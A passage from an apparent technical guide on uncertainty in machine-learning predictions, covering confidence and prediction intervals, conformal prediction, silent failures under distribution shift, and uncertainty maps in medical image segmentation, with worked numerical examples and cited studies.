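| Average entropy of an ensemble's members | "The models rate this case as ambiguous" | "More data would not help" |
| Disagreement within an ensemble | "The models disagree about this case" | "More training data would settle this" |
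| Distance from the training examples | "The training data contain few similar cases" | "This prediction is probably wrong" |
| Output trained on annotator disagreement | "Experts often disagree about cases like this" | "Nobody could know the answer" |

Developers can test a claim that more training data would help by retraining the model on more labelled cases and checking whether errors decrease most where the epistemic estimate was high. If they claim that more data would not help, they should state which data they mean, because another scan or a blood test might still resolve the case.

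Before showing a separate number for each kind of uncertainty, developers should also check how strongly the two numbers correlate on their own data. If the correlation is close to 1, the second number gives users almost no new information and may lead them to think the system can tell the two kinds apart when it can't. A single total is then better. In the experiments by Wimmer and colleagues, the total behaved fairly sensibly even where its division into two parts did not.

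## Confidence intervals, prediction intervals and prediction sets

A range such as 40 to 60 is often easier to use than a variance or an entropy because it has the same units as the prediction. But people call at least four different ranges a "confidence interval". The first is for a model's accuracy, the second for the average outcome of many similar cases, and the third for the outcome of a single new case. The fourth, a Bayesian credible interval, also depends on what someone believed before seeing the data.

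### A range for the model's accuracy

Suppose a model labels 90 of 100 test images correctly. Another 100 images of the same kind would probably give a slightly different accuracy. A confidence interval allows for this variation when estimating the true accuracy, which is the accuracy over all images of this kind. For a proportion *p̂* measured on *n* cases, a good choice is the Wilson interval:

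[*p̂* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z* √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For a 95% interval, *z* is 1.96. With 90 of 100 images correct, the numerator is .919 ± .062, and dividing by 1.038 gives a range of about 83% to 94%. With 900 of 1,000 correct, the range is about 88% to 92%. Ten times as many images make the interval about 3.2 times narrower, because its width is roughly proportional to 1/√*n*.

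If many researchers each drew their own test set and computed a 95% confidence interval, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true accuracy. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026) points out that coverage applies to such a series and not to a single interval, so it is a mistake to conclude that the true accuracy has a 95% probability of lying between 83% and 94%. A more harmful mistake is to think that each prediction has an 83% to 94% chance of being right. The interval describes the model's overall accuracy, so it is the same for a patch with a top-class probability of .96 as for one with .61.

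Many papers use a simpler formula based on the normal distribution, *p̂* ± 1.96 √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*). For 90 correct images out of 100, it gives 84% to 96%. But for 20 out of 20, it gives 100% to 100%, which leaves no room for doubt, while the Wilson interval gives 84% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated tests of models with known true accuracy. With 100 cases, the simple formula's 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson interval did better. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance* (2026) reports that the share of 95% Wilson intervals containing the true accuracy is usually within 2.5 percentage points of 95%. The lowest share was 89%, for 11 cases and a true accuracy of 95%.

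All these formulas assume independent cases. Suppose the 100 images come from ten patients, and the model is right on every image of nine patients and wrong on every image of the tenth. The test then contains little more information than nine right answers out of ten, for which the Wilson interval is 60% to 98%. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (2026) handles such data by drawing whole participants at random, with replacement, 10,000 times and recomputing the result for each draw. The interval runs between two percentiles of these results. This keeps each participant's images together, but it can't make up for having few participants. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals from resampling were too narrow for small test sets even when the cases were independent.

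The number of cases needed also depends on the measure of performance. In tests on 24 medical imaging tasks, André and colleagues found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand cases. Averages that weight every class equally needed more cases than pooled results.

### A range for an average outcome or for one new outcome

Suppose an ensemble predicts that an operation will last 50 minutes. Its members' predictions have a standard deviation of 3 minutes, which is the model's epistemic uncertainty. Operations with identical inputs still vary in length, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes, which is the aleatoric uncertainty.

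The 95% confidence interval for the average length of all operations with these inputs uses only the first standard deviation, 3 minutes, so it is 50 ± 1.96 × 3, or about 44 to 56 minutes. The 95% prediction interval for the length of the next operation uses both. Their variances add up to 3² + 4² = 25, so the combined standard deviation is 5 minutes and the interval is 50 ± 1.96 × 5, or about 40 to 60 minutes.

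A hospital that used the narrower range to book operating rooms would be making a common mistake, because only about 76% of such operations would last between 44 and 56 minutes. More training data would not make the two ranges match. If it reduced the ensemble's spread to zero, the range for the average would shrink to a single value, 50 minutes, but the prediction interval would still be about 42 to 58 minutes.

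These calculations assume that the model's error and the noise are independent and normally distributed, that both standard deviations are correct, and that the predictions are right on average. If the model's predictions for this type of operation are on average 6 minutes too long, the range for the average contains the true value only 48% of the time and the prediction interval contains the outcome 78% of the time. The ensemble's spread may not reveal this, because all its members can share the same error. The noise may also not be normal, for example if a few operations have complications and last for hours. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) warn in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* that an estimated standard deviation can then be unreliable even with unlimited data.

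### Credible intervals

A 95% Bayesian credible interval has a 95% probability of containing the true value. People often wrongly interpret a 95% confidence interval this way. Calculating a credible interval requires a prior, which is a probability distribution for the true value before the test.

If every accuracy from 0% to 100% is equally likely before the test, 90 correct answers and 10 wrong ones give a beta distribution with parameters 91 and 11. The middle 95% of this distribution runs from about 83% to 94%, the same as the Wilson interval after rounding. If the prior instead comes from an earlier test in which the model got 70 of 100 cases right, the parameters are 161 and 41, and the interval is about 74% to 85%. This interval may be badly wrong if the earlier test used a different kind of image.

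| Range | Correct reading | Common misreading |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence interval for accuracy, 83% to 94% | The method captures the true accuracy in about 95% of repeated tests | Each prediction has an 83% to 94% chance of being right |
| Confidence interval for an average outcome, 44 to 56 minutes | The method captures the true average about 95% of the time | 95% of operations last 44 to 56 minutes |
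| Prediction interval, 40 to 60 minutes | About 95% of such intervals contain the new outcome | The average could easily be 40 or 60 |
| Credible interval for accuracy, 83% to 94% | Given the prior and the data, the true accuracy has a 95% probability of being in this range | The probability is 95% whatever the prior |

### How conformal prediction builds a set

Conformal prediction replaces assumptions about normal noise with a check on past errors. For a classifier, it produces a prediction set, or list of possible classes. Angelopoulos and Bates describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. For the model of prostate tissue and a target of 90%, it works like this:

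1. Set aside some labelled patches that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them. These are the calibration cases.
2. Give each one a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gave to its true class. A high score means that the model did badly.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. The rank is (99 + 1) × .9 = 90, rounded up when it is not a whole number.
4. For a new patch, include every class whose score would be no higher than the cut-off.

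If the cut-off is .7, the set includes every class with a probability of at least .3. A patch with probabilities [.01, .02, .01, .96] for benign tissue and patterns 3, 4 and 5 then has the set {5}. The doubtful patch, with [.01, .02, .36, .61], has the set {4, 5}.

A more accurate model might have a cut-off of .3, so a class would need a probability of at least .7 to be included. The doubtful patch would then have an empty set, because none of its classes reaches .7. Adaptive prediction sets avoid this by adding classes from most to least probable until their total reaches a cut-off. If that cut-off is .9, the doubtful patch gets {4, 5}, because .61 is below the cut-off and adding .36 brings the total to .97. Angelopoulos and Bates recommend adaptive sets because the simpler method, although it gives the smallest sets on average, tends to cover hard groups of cases too rarely and easy ones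 too often.

### Why the guarantee holds

The guarantee requires exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration cases and the new case is equally likely. Independent cases from the same source meet this condition.

If there are no ties, the new patch's score for its true class is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100 when it is ranked together with the 99 calibration scores. The set misses the true class only if this score is above the 90th smallest calibration score, which means its rank is between 91 and 100. The probability of that is 10/100, so the set has a 90% probability of containing the true class.

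This argument holds even if the model is inaccurate. If the scores are random, the sets still reach 90% coverage, but they are useless because they include many classes at random. With fewer than nine calibration cases, the required rank is higher than the number of scores, so every set must include every class.

The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With one fixed set of 99 cases, the true coverage follows a beta distribution with parameters 90 and 10, so it falls between about 85% and 94% nine times out of ten. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest using about 1,000 calibration cases, which typically gives coverage between 88% and 92%. When labels are scarce, full conformal prediction is another option. It uses all the labelled cases for both training and calibration, but takes much more computing. *Scaling Full Conformal Image Classifiers* (2026) develops this approach for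 images, to make the sets more stable when data are limited.

The same ranking argument works for quantities other than class probabilities. Kalita and Singh used it to certify that mild changes, such as a slight blur, would not alter an image's predicted label. They measured how much such changes shifted the logits of calibration images, then certified a new image if the gap between its two highest logits was larger than almost all of those shifts. The method needs no labels, and its error rate stayed within the stated limit in all 84 runs. It certifies only that the predicted label is stable, so the label can still be wrong.

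### Intervals whose width varies by case

For a predicted quantity, the simplest conformal score is the size of the error. If the 90th smallest of 99 calibration errors is 9 minutes, every operation gets its predicted length ± 9 minutes. The coverage is right on average, but a routine operation gets the same width as a complicated one. Dividing each error by the model's uncertainty estimate before ranking gives wider intervals to cases with higher estimates. However, a model that fits its training data closely makes very small errors on that data, so an uncertainty estimate learned from those errors can be poor.

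*Conformalized Quantile Regression* (Romano, Patterson and Candès, 2019) introduced a method that instead trains a model to predict the ends of the interval. For a 90% interval, these are the 5% and 95% quantiles, the values that 5% and 95% of outcomes should fall below. For the 95% quantile, training penalises the model by .95 for each minute that an outcome is above its prediction and .05 for each minute that it is below. The average penalty is lowest when 95% of outcomes are below the prediction.

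The learned ends may still be wrong, so a conformal step corrects them. The score of a calibration case is its distance outside the interval, or a negative number if it is inside:

score = the larger of (lower end − outcome) and (outcome − upper end)

If the interval is 40 to 60 minutes, an operation that lasts 63 minutes scores 3 because it is 3 minutes outside, and one that lasts 57 minutes scores −3 because it is 3 minutes inside. If the 90th smallest of 99 scores is 2, every interval grows by 2 minutes at each end. The interval for a complicated operation widens from 40–60 to 38–62 minutes, and the interval for a routine one from 48–52 to 46–54. If the 90th smallest score is −1, the intervals were too wide, and each end moves in by 1 minute.

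Romano and colleagues compared methods on 11 datasets with a target of 90%. Lengths are relative to the average size of the outcomes.

| Method | Random forest: length | Random forest: coverage | Neural network: length | Neural network: coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal, fixed width | 2.24 | 89.99% | 2.16 | 89.92% |
| Conformal, errors divided by estimated uncertainty | 1.82 | 89.95% | 1.81 | 89.95% |
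| Quantile regression without the conformal step | 2.23 | 92.62% | 1.49 | 88.51% |
| Conformalised quantile regression | 1.41 | 90.33% | 1.40 | 90.05% |

The conformal step brought coverage close to 90% for both types of model, and the intervals were also the shortest. Tuning may explain part of the reduction in length, since Romano and colleagues adjusted the quantiles only in the conformalised version. The uncorrected neural network fell only 1.5 points short of the target, but they cite other tests in which such networks, depending on their settings, had coverage well below 50% against a target of 95%.

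Rhodes and colleagues also vary the width, by building each interval from a random forest's errors on similar training cases. Across 35 datasets, about 200 similar cases were generally enough to reach the target coverage. This coverage was only observed in tests, whereas conformal prediction guarantees it for any number of cases.

### Coverage for each patient or group

The conformal guarantee holds on average over all cases. In a hypothetical example from Angelopoulos and Bates, 90% of people belong to group A and 10% to group B. If the prediction sets always contain the true class for group A and never for group B, the overall coverage is still exactly 90%.

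Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found a milder version of this in images of seven skin conditions. Their adaptive prediction sets met the coverage target overall, but coverage was above the target for ordinary moles, the most common class, and below it for every other class, including melanoma.

Ideally, the coverage would be at least 90% for every possible combination of inputs, a property called conditional coverage. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2019) explain in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* why no useful method can guarantee this for continuous inputs without assumptions about the data. Earlier proofs by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman show that a method with this guarantee would produce intervals of infinite expected length at almost every input. If the inputs include exact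 weights and blood values, the data contain no other patient identical to the new one. Outcomes for this exact combination could therefore differ greatly from those of similar patients without the data showing it.

Barber and colleagues' own theorem concerns a weaker guarantee of 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of the population, however one chooses the group. A crude way to achieve this is to aim for 99.5% coverage overall. The intervals then miss at most 0.5% of people, so even if all of these people belong to the same tenth of the population, the miss rate in that tenth is at most 5%. The theorem shows that no method can achieve the guarantee with an essentially shorter expected interval length. If outcomes vary normally and by the same amount for everyone, moving from 95% to 99.5% coverage widens the intervals from ±1.96 to ±2.81 standard deviations. Extending the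 guarantee to every group of at least 1% would require 99.95% coverage overall, or ±3.48 standard deviations.

Guarantees are possible for a limited number of groups chosen in advance, such as men under 25. The simplest way is to calibrate each group separately. If groups overlap, Barber and colleagues calculate an interval width for each large enough group that a patient belongs to and use the largest width. Classes can also be calibrated separately. If the cut-off among melanomas is .9, a set includes melanoma whenever its probability is at least .1, even if other classes need .3. Separate calibration produces larger sets and requires more labelled cases. Mehrtens and colleagues note that rare diseases may not provide enough cases, and that any extra ones might be more useful for training the classifier.

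### When the data change

The guarantee can also fail under distribution shift, because the new cases are no longer exchangeable with the calibration cases. Mehrtens and colleagues trained and calibrated a model on lymph-node tissue from three clinics. Coverage met the target on new images from those clinics but not on images from two others.

A change in how common each class is can lower the coverage of prediction sets. Suppose the sets contain the true class for 97.5% of healthy patches and 60% of tumour patches. If 80% of patches are healthy, the overall coverage is 0.8 × 97.5% + 0.2 × 60% = 90%. At a clinic where half the patches contain tumours, coverage drops to 79%, although the model handles each kind of patch as before. Mehrtens and colleagues produced this type of failure by changing the mix of classes in their test set. If the new mix is known, reweighting the calibration cases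 to match it can correct the problem.

When the images themselves change, the most direct remedy is to recalibrate on labelled cases from the new source. In the same tests, recalibrating on 1,000 images from the two new clinics restored coverage to the target. Each new clinic would need its own labelled images, and the coverage would still be only an average over that clinic's cases.

Other recent work tries to spread coverage more evenly. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) aims to limit an overall measure of the conditional coverage error, because the error cannot be eliminated. With *k* = 2, such a measure squares the miss rates, averages them and takes the square root, so it penalises concentrated misses. A miss rate of 10% for everyone gives √(0.1²) = 0.10. A miss rate of 100% in a tenth of the population and zero elsewhere gives √(0.1 × 1²) = 0.32, although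 the average miss rate is 10% in both cases.

*Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Reliable and Explainable Medical Image Classification* (2026) aims for equal coverage across sets of different sizes. One can check for this by measuring the coverage separately for each size, as in this made-up example:

| Classes in the set | Cases | Sets containing the true class | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 679 | 97% |
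| 2 | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| 3 or more | 100 | 61 | 61% |
| All | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

Overall coverage is exactly on target, but the largest sets, which belong to the hardest cases, miss the true class 39% of the time. Even equal coverage across set sizes would not ensure equal coverage across diseases or groups of patients.

### A small set can still be wrong

A prediction set with only one class can be wrong, and the coverage doesn't determine how often. Mehrtens and colleagues show this with an example that has two classes and a coverage of 90%. Suppose 80 of 100 patients get only the correct class, 10 get both classes and 10 get only the wrong class. The one-class sets are then right for 80 of 90 patients, or 89%. But the coverage would also be 90% if 90 patients got both classes and 10 got only the wrong class, in which case every one-class set would be wrong.

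On the skin images, one-class sets contained the true class more often than the target rate. Mehrtens and colleagues attribute this to the network's confidence, which already tends to be higher for correct predictions. The conformal step adds no guarantee for one-class sets specifically, and a user could get a similar benefit by selecting the predictions with the highest top-class probability.

Selecting cases after computing their intervals causes a similar problem for predicted quantities. For example, if a hospital acts only on predictions above a threshold, the intervals for those cases may miss the true value more often than the stated rate. *Selective conformal inference with false coverage-statement rate control* (2023) shows how to adjust the intervals to limit the expected share that miss among the selected cases.

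Selective classification, which keeps only predictions above a confidence threshold, is a better tool for guaranteeing accuracy on the cases it keeps. Mehrtens and colleagues tried this on the lymph-node images and could guarantee higher accuracies with 10,000 calibration images than with 1,000.

Prediction sets are also less informative when there are few classes. With two classes, a set is useful only if it contains just one, because a doctor learns nothing new from a set with both. When Mehrtens and colleagues grouped the seven skin conditions into benign and malignant, most of the sets at high coverage contained both.

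## Errors that uncertainty measures miss

Some wrong predictions come with a high confidence score or a narrow interval, so nobody thinks to review them. *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) calls these errors silent failures. By contrast, a prediction set that lists both benign and malignant gives a doctor little information, but it shows that the model is uncertain. Silent failures have several causes, and a check that catches one kind can miss another.

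### Confidence that rises away from the training data

In a common type of neural network, the top-class probability eventually rises as inputs become less like the training data, although one might expect it to fall. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks built from ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero and pass positive ones through unchanged.

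This happens because the network divides the space of inputs into a finite number of flat-sided regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input. The boundaries are the points where a unit switches between outputting zero and passing its input through. Multiplying an input by a growing factor α moves it outwards in a straight line. A straight line can't leave one of these regions and come back, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there on, each logit changes at a constant rate. Unless two classes tie for the highest rate, the gap between the top class and the others grows without limit, and softmax gives the top class a probability close to 1.

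Suppose that the logits for two classes in the outermost region are 0.3α + 1 and 0.1α + 2. The gap between them is 0.2α − 1:

| α | Gap | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | .50 |
| 10 | 1 | .73 |
| 20 | 3 | .95 |
| 50 | 9 | .9999 |

Temperature scaling only delays the effect. With a temperature of 2, the probability reaches .9999 at α = 95 instead of 50. A radial basis function network behaves better because its units respond only to inputs near the training examples. Far from the data, all its logits approach zero and every class gets about the same probability.

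Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem does not strictly apply to images. As a test, Hein and colleagues scaled up images of random noise until a network trained on CIFAR-10 was 99.9% confident in some class, which took a median factor of 8.1. They then forced the pixels back into the valid range, and 99.9% of the images still had a top-class probability above .95.

The same network was also overconfident on real photographs. Its average top-class probability was .95 on CIFAR-10 test images and .80 on house numbers, which belong to none of its classes. Hein and colleagues then trained a network to spread its probability evenly over the classes when given noise. Its average on house numbers fell to .26, with no loss of accuracy on CIFAR-10. However, its average stayed at .76 on photographs from CIFAR-100, so training on noise did not prevent high confidence on unfamiliar objects.

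Many newer image classifiers are transformers, and the theorem does not cover their attention layers. That is not evidence that their confidence drops on inputs far from the training data.

### Errors that a whole ensemble shares

An ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty from disagreement among its members, so it can't detect a mistake that they all make. Suppose every network in an ensemble predicts that an operation will last 50 minutes, but such operations last 62 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 4 minutes. The estimated epistemic uncertainty is zero, although the prediction is 12 minutes too short on average. How the mistake affects the aleatoric estimate depends on what caused it.

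The hospital's records may leave out the first 12 minutes of every operation. The networks then learn an average of 50 minutes and a standard deviation of 4, which fit the records perfectly. Alternatively, the records may be correct, but training may have kept the networks' predictions too smooth to follow a jump to 62 minutes for this kind of operation. The noise variance they learn then includes the square of the 12-minute error, so it is 12² + 4² = 160, which gives a standard deviation of 12.6 minutes.

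| | Wrong records | Predictions too smooth |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemic standard deviation | 0 | 0 |
| Aleatoric standard deviation | 4 minutes | 12.6 minutes |
| 95% prediction interval | 42 to 58 minutes | 25 to 75 minutes |
| Operations inside the interval | 15% | Over 99% |

The interval misses most operations with the wrong records. It contains nearly all of them with the smooth predictions, but the display attributes the uncertainty to noise even though a better model would remove 90% of the variance.

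Jiménez, Jürgens and Waegeman (2025), in *Epistemic uncertainty estimation methods are fundamentally incomplete*, argue that the most popular methods miss errors caused by bias. They divide a model's expected error into noise, variance and bias. Bias is the difference between the truth and the average prediction of all the models the same training method could have produced. They count it as epistemic, since more data or a better model could reduce it. But a method that measures only the spread of predictions can't estimate bias, because that would require knowing the truth. Even a network flexible enough to represent the right answer can be biased, because the usual precautions against fitting noise also smooth out real patterns.

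One demonstration uses an artificial curve that swings rapidly on the left, where there is almost no noise, and changes slowly on the right, where there is a lot. An ensemble smoothed out some of the swings. On the left, its aleatoric estimate was therefore too high and its epistemic estimate stayed low, although the error came from the model.

Jiménez and colleagues also argue that ensembles capture only part of the variance. The members usually share one training set and differ only in random choices such as their starting weights, so their spread leaves out how much the predictions would change with a different sample of data. To measure both sources of variation, the researchers drew 20 datasets from the same source and trained ten networks on each. Predictions varied less within an ordinary ensemble than across all these networks. Training each member on a resampled version of one dataset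 still gave too low an estimate of the variance.

The word "incomplete" is fair if epistemic uncertainty means everything that could be reduced. The tests by Wizgall and colleagues, in which methods tended to miss the model's own error, are consistent with this. An ensemble's spread can still be useful as a lower bound, and Jiménez and colleagues recommend reading it that way in safety-critical work. They also advise checking separately for bias on held-out data. In the example, this check would expose the overly smooth predictions, but not the wrong records if the held-out cases came from the same records.

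### Scores that depend on size and wording

An open-vocabulary object detector searches an image for whatever the user describes, such as "a dog", and draws a box with a confidence score. The score comes from the similarity between the features of the image region and those of the phrase. Users may read it as the probability that the box is right. Soon and Hsieh (2026), in *Confidence Scores in Open-Vocabulary Detection Are a Biased Mixture*, show that it also depends on the size of the object and the wording of the request. These are average scores from one detector, GroundingDINO, over eight kinds of object:

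| Object | Specific request ("a dog") | Generic request ("an object") |
|---|---|---|
| Large (at least 96 × 96 pixels) | .41 | .19 |
| Small (under 32 × 32 pixels) | .17 | .07 |

Two other detectors also gave large objects higher scores. The generic request probably lowers the score because "an object" matches almost everything, but only loosely.

Soon and Hsieh attribute the size effect to the way a detector averages features over a region. Averaging fewer pixels leaves more noise, which reduces the similarity to the phrase. They approximate the score as *c*(1 − κ/(2*a*)), where *c* is the similarity without noise, *a* is the area in pixels and κ depends on the amount of noise. If *c* is .5 and κ is 400, an object of 1,000 pixels scores .40 and one of 10,000 pixels scores .49, although both match the phrase equally well.

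Small objects are also harder to detect, so their scores should be somewhat lower. But the scores were too low for objects of every size, by an average of .38 for small objects and .21 for large ones. The danger is therefore a missed object rather than a confident false alarm. If the display hides boxes that score below .3, a correct box around a distant car might score .1 and never appear, and the user would see no sign of doubt.

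Finding half of the small objects required a score cut-off of .13, compared with .48 for large ones. Soon and Hsieh tried rescaling the scores by object size. In images with both small and large objects, this raised the share of small objects found among the ten highest-scoring boxes from 35% to 42%. It also moved false detections up the ranking, and average precision, which measures the quality of the whole ranking, fell from .50 to .48.

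### Silent failures in medical images

Bungert and colleagues tested nine confidence scores on four medical tasks under three kinds of distribution shift. Corruption shifts changed the images, for example with blur, noise or altered brightness. Acquisition shifts came from new clinics, data sources or laboratory batches. Manifestation shifts involved forms of a disease absent from the training data. The table gives the AURC (the average error rate among accepted cases) for top-class probability.

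| Task | No shift | Corruption | Acquisition | Manifestation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 15.3% | 18.6% | 23.1% | Not tested |
| Skin lesions | 0.5% | 0.9% | 0.8% | 49.3% |
| Cell microscopy | 13.3% | 55.6% | 32.4% | Not tested |
| Lung nodules | 6.7% | 8.2% | Not tested | 12.1% |

No other type of score beat top-class probability across the range of shifts, though averaging it over dropout runs helped slightly. Bungert and colleagues found substantial rates of silent failure in three of the four tasks and judged the systems too unreliable for high-stakes medical use. The skin-lesion model performed well on corrupted images and images from new clinics, but on new types of lesion, about half of the labels it would have kept were wrong.

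To find out why errors went unnoticed, the researchers plotted the images by their features inside the network. Some malignant lesions from a new clinic lay deep among the benign ones because they were smaller, brighter and rounder than the malignant lesions in the training data. The network therefore represented them as typical benign lesions. A trust score computed from the same features would probably miss these errors too, since the lesions' nearest neighbours are benign.

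Good performance at one new site also did not carry over to the next. One score ranked first on skin images from a New York cancer centre but fell behind on images from a Barcelona hospital. Dropout made failure detection worse on darkened X-rays and better on brightened ones.

These results are from 2023, and newer scores may do better. In 2026, Shin and Kim reported good results under shift for their own score, but a benchmark by Steinmetz and colleagues had no consistent winner on medical images.

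### Wrong answers without a score

Vision-language models give written answers to questions about images, often without a confidence score. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) asked ten of them whether photographs contained certain common objects. In the hard cases, the object had little to do with the rest of the scene or looked unusual. GPT-4o answered 92% of ordinary cases and 65% of hard ones correctly, and Gemini answered 91% and 64%. Guessing would give 50%.

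Asking the models to reason step by step did not reliably improve accuracy. It raised Gemini's to 73% on hard cases but lowered GPT-4o's to 78% on ordinary cases.

Lin and colleagues measured whether the answers were right but not how confident the models were, so the study doesn't show whether a trust score would have caught the errors. They also selected the hard cases using two other models that match images with text, keeping the objects that both models matched poorly, so the drop would probably be smaller on a random sample of photographs. The ten models tested date from 2024 and 2025, and current ones may do better. But a user who receives only "no" as an answer still can't tell whether the case was a hard one.

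### How many errors imperfect scores remove

A score that misses some errors can still be worth using, and the case for this is strong on familiar data. In an example from Galil and colleagues, handing over the lowest-scoring fifth of the images cut the error rate on the rest to about a tenth. Bungert and colleagues also accept that confidence scores reduce silent failures.

On unfamiliar data, the benefit varies far more. The following figures come from the ordinary networks that Hein and colleagues tested, with the cut-off set to accept 95% of familiar images:

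| Training data | Unfamiliar images | Share stopped by the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Clothing | 88% |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 photographs | 65% |
| Handwritten digits | Handwritten letters | 63% |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | House numbers | 22% |
| CIFAR-100 photographs | House numbers | 14% |

The networks are old, but the range from 14% to 88% shows that success in one setting is a poor predictor of success in another. This supports keeping the score, but not relying on it alone.

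### Checks outside the model

The most direct way to check a model at a new hospital is to label a random sample of cases from there. If the model was 95% accurate where it was developed and gets 80 of 100 cases right at the new hospital, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy there is 71% to 87%, so the drop is almost certainly real.

The sample must include cases with high confidence scores, because doctors who look only at referred cases will never see a silent failure. If 3% of the confident predictions are wrong, a random sample of 100 of them has a 95% chance of containing at least one error. The new labels should also come from an independent source, such as a biopsy or a fresh timing of operations, or they may repeat the mistakes in the training data.

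Monitoring the inputs needs no labels, so it can start on the first day. Suppose the training images have an average brightness of .45 with a standard deviation of .10, and 100 images from a new scanner average .55. A single image at .55 would be unremarkable, but the average of 100 images should vary by only about .01, so a difference of .10 is a clear warning.

The share of referred cases can serve the same purpose. The CIFAR-10 cut-off refers 5% of familiar images and 22% of house numbers. It misses most house numbers, but if they replaced the familiar images, the jump in referrals from 5% to 22% would be hard to overlook.

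A change in the inputs may turn out to be harmless, and some errors occur without any visible change, so monitoring can't replace labelled cases:

| Cause of the error | Does monitoring inputs catch it? | Does a labelled sample catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty or different scanner | Often | Yes, if the sample is large enough |
| New form of a disease that resembles another class | Often not | Yes, if the sample contains enough such cases |
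| Systematic mistake in the training labels | No | Only if the new labels are independent |
| Small objects below the detector's cut-off | Only if object sizes change | Only if someone searches the whole image, not just the boxes |

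## How uncertainty maps of images are computed and tested

A confidence score for a whole image can be used to decide whether a doctor should review it. An uncertainty map shows where in the image to look by giving each pixel a separate value. Most of these maps come from segmentation, in which a model outlines a tumour, an organ or a car by assigning a class to every pixel.

### From several predictions to one map

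The usual method treats each pixel as a small classification problem. An ensemble gives each pixel several probabilities, and the map shows either their standard deviation or the entropy of their average. Suppose two networks estimate the probability of tumour for each pixel in a 3 × 3 patch, with a tumour on the left and healthy tissue on the right. Each cell of the table lists the left, middle and right pixels of one row:

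| Row | Network 1 | Network 2 | Average | Standard deviation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | .98, .90, .05 | .96, .50, .03 | .97, .70, .04 | .01, .20, .01 | .19, .88, .24 |
| Middle | .97, .50, .04 | .97, .50, .02 | .97, .50, .03 | 0, 0, .01 | .19, 1, .19 |
| Bottom | .95, .60, .02 | .97, .20, .04 | .96, .40, .03 | .01, .20, .01 | .24, .97, .19 |

The entropy map marks the whole middle column, where the edge of the tumour lies, but the standard deviation map misses the central pixel. Both networks give this pixel a probability of .5, so its standard deviation is 0, as low as inside the tumour, while its entropy is at the maximum of 1 bit. A standard deviation map shows only where the networks disagree, so it can leave an edge blank even if every network gives it a probability near .5.

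### What separate pixel values lose

Neighbouring pixels tend to be right or wrong together, and a map of separate values can't show this. Suppose an ensemble produces two outlines of a possible lesion in a row of four pixels, where 1 means lesion:

| What is in doubt | Outline 1 | Outline 2 | Average for each pixel | Size of the lesion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether there is a lesion | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0, 0 | .5 | 4 pixels or none |
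| Where the lesion is | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 1, 1 | .5 | 2 pixels |

The maps are identical, but only one of these patients might be healthy.

The same problem affects measurements. Suppose a map shows 80 pixels that are certain to be tumour, surrounded by 20 edge pixels that each have a probability of .5. The expected area is 90 pixels. If the edge pixels varied independently, like 20 coin flips, the area would have a standard deviation of 2.2 pixels. If either all or none of them belong to the tumour, the area is either 100 or 80 pixels, and the standard deviation is 10.

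### Sampling whole outlines

Some models therefore produce complete alternative outlines. Christensen, Dahl and colleagues (2026) compare several in *Rethinking Uncertainty Quantification and Entanglement in Image Segmentation*. The Probabilistic U-Net adds two networks to a U-Net, a standard segmentation network. During training, one takes an image with an expert's outline and summarises that way of outlining it as a short list of numbers. The other takes only the image and learns which lists are plausible. For a new image, the system draws a plausible list at random and produces a matching outline, so a single draw can include or leave out a whole lesion.

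A stochastic segmentation network (SSN) draws the logits of all the pixels together. Suppose the tumour logit at each of two neighbouring pixels is 3 times the same random number, and the background logit is 0. A draw of 1 gives both pixels a tumour probability of .95, and a draw of −1 gives both .05. Each pixel's probability averages .5 across draws, but the two always change together. A full table of how every pixel varies with every other would have about 268 million entries for an image of 128 × 128 pixels. Christensen and colleagues' version instead learns ten patterns of joint variation for each image, plus a separate variance for each pixel.

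When a user draws a box around an organ, the Segment Anything Model and its relatives return an outline of the organ. Part of the uncertainty comes from the user, because another user might draw a slightly different box. Germani, Nyangoh-Timoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Prompt Dependence to Evaluate Segmentation Reliability in Gynecological MRI*, trained a small network to predict which boxes are plausible for a given scan. They sampled 1,000 boxes per image, ran the segmentation model on each and computed the entropy at every pixel. This method captures different opinions about where the organ ends as well as unsteady drawing, whereas slightly shifting one fixed box would capture only unsteady drawing.

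They also measured how far the plausible boxes spread, which they call prompt ambiguity, and the smallest change to a box that noticeably alters the outline. Both were related to outline quality, measured by the Dice score, which is twice the area that two outlines share divided by the sum of their areas. For example, outlines of 100 and 80 pixels that share 72 score 144/180 = .80. In bladder scans with the model MobileSAM, the average Dice score was .29 when ambiguity and sensitivity to small changes were both high, and .73 when both were low.

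Germani and colleagues call the correlations with quality strong, but those for ambiguity were only −.30 to −.45. The correlation for sensitivity reversed direction in one of the four combinations of dataset and model. They also took the boxes from existing manual outlines instead of asking several users to draw them, so the spread may not match how much real users differ.

### Contours with a guarantee

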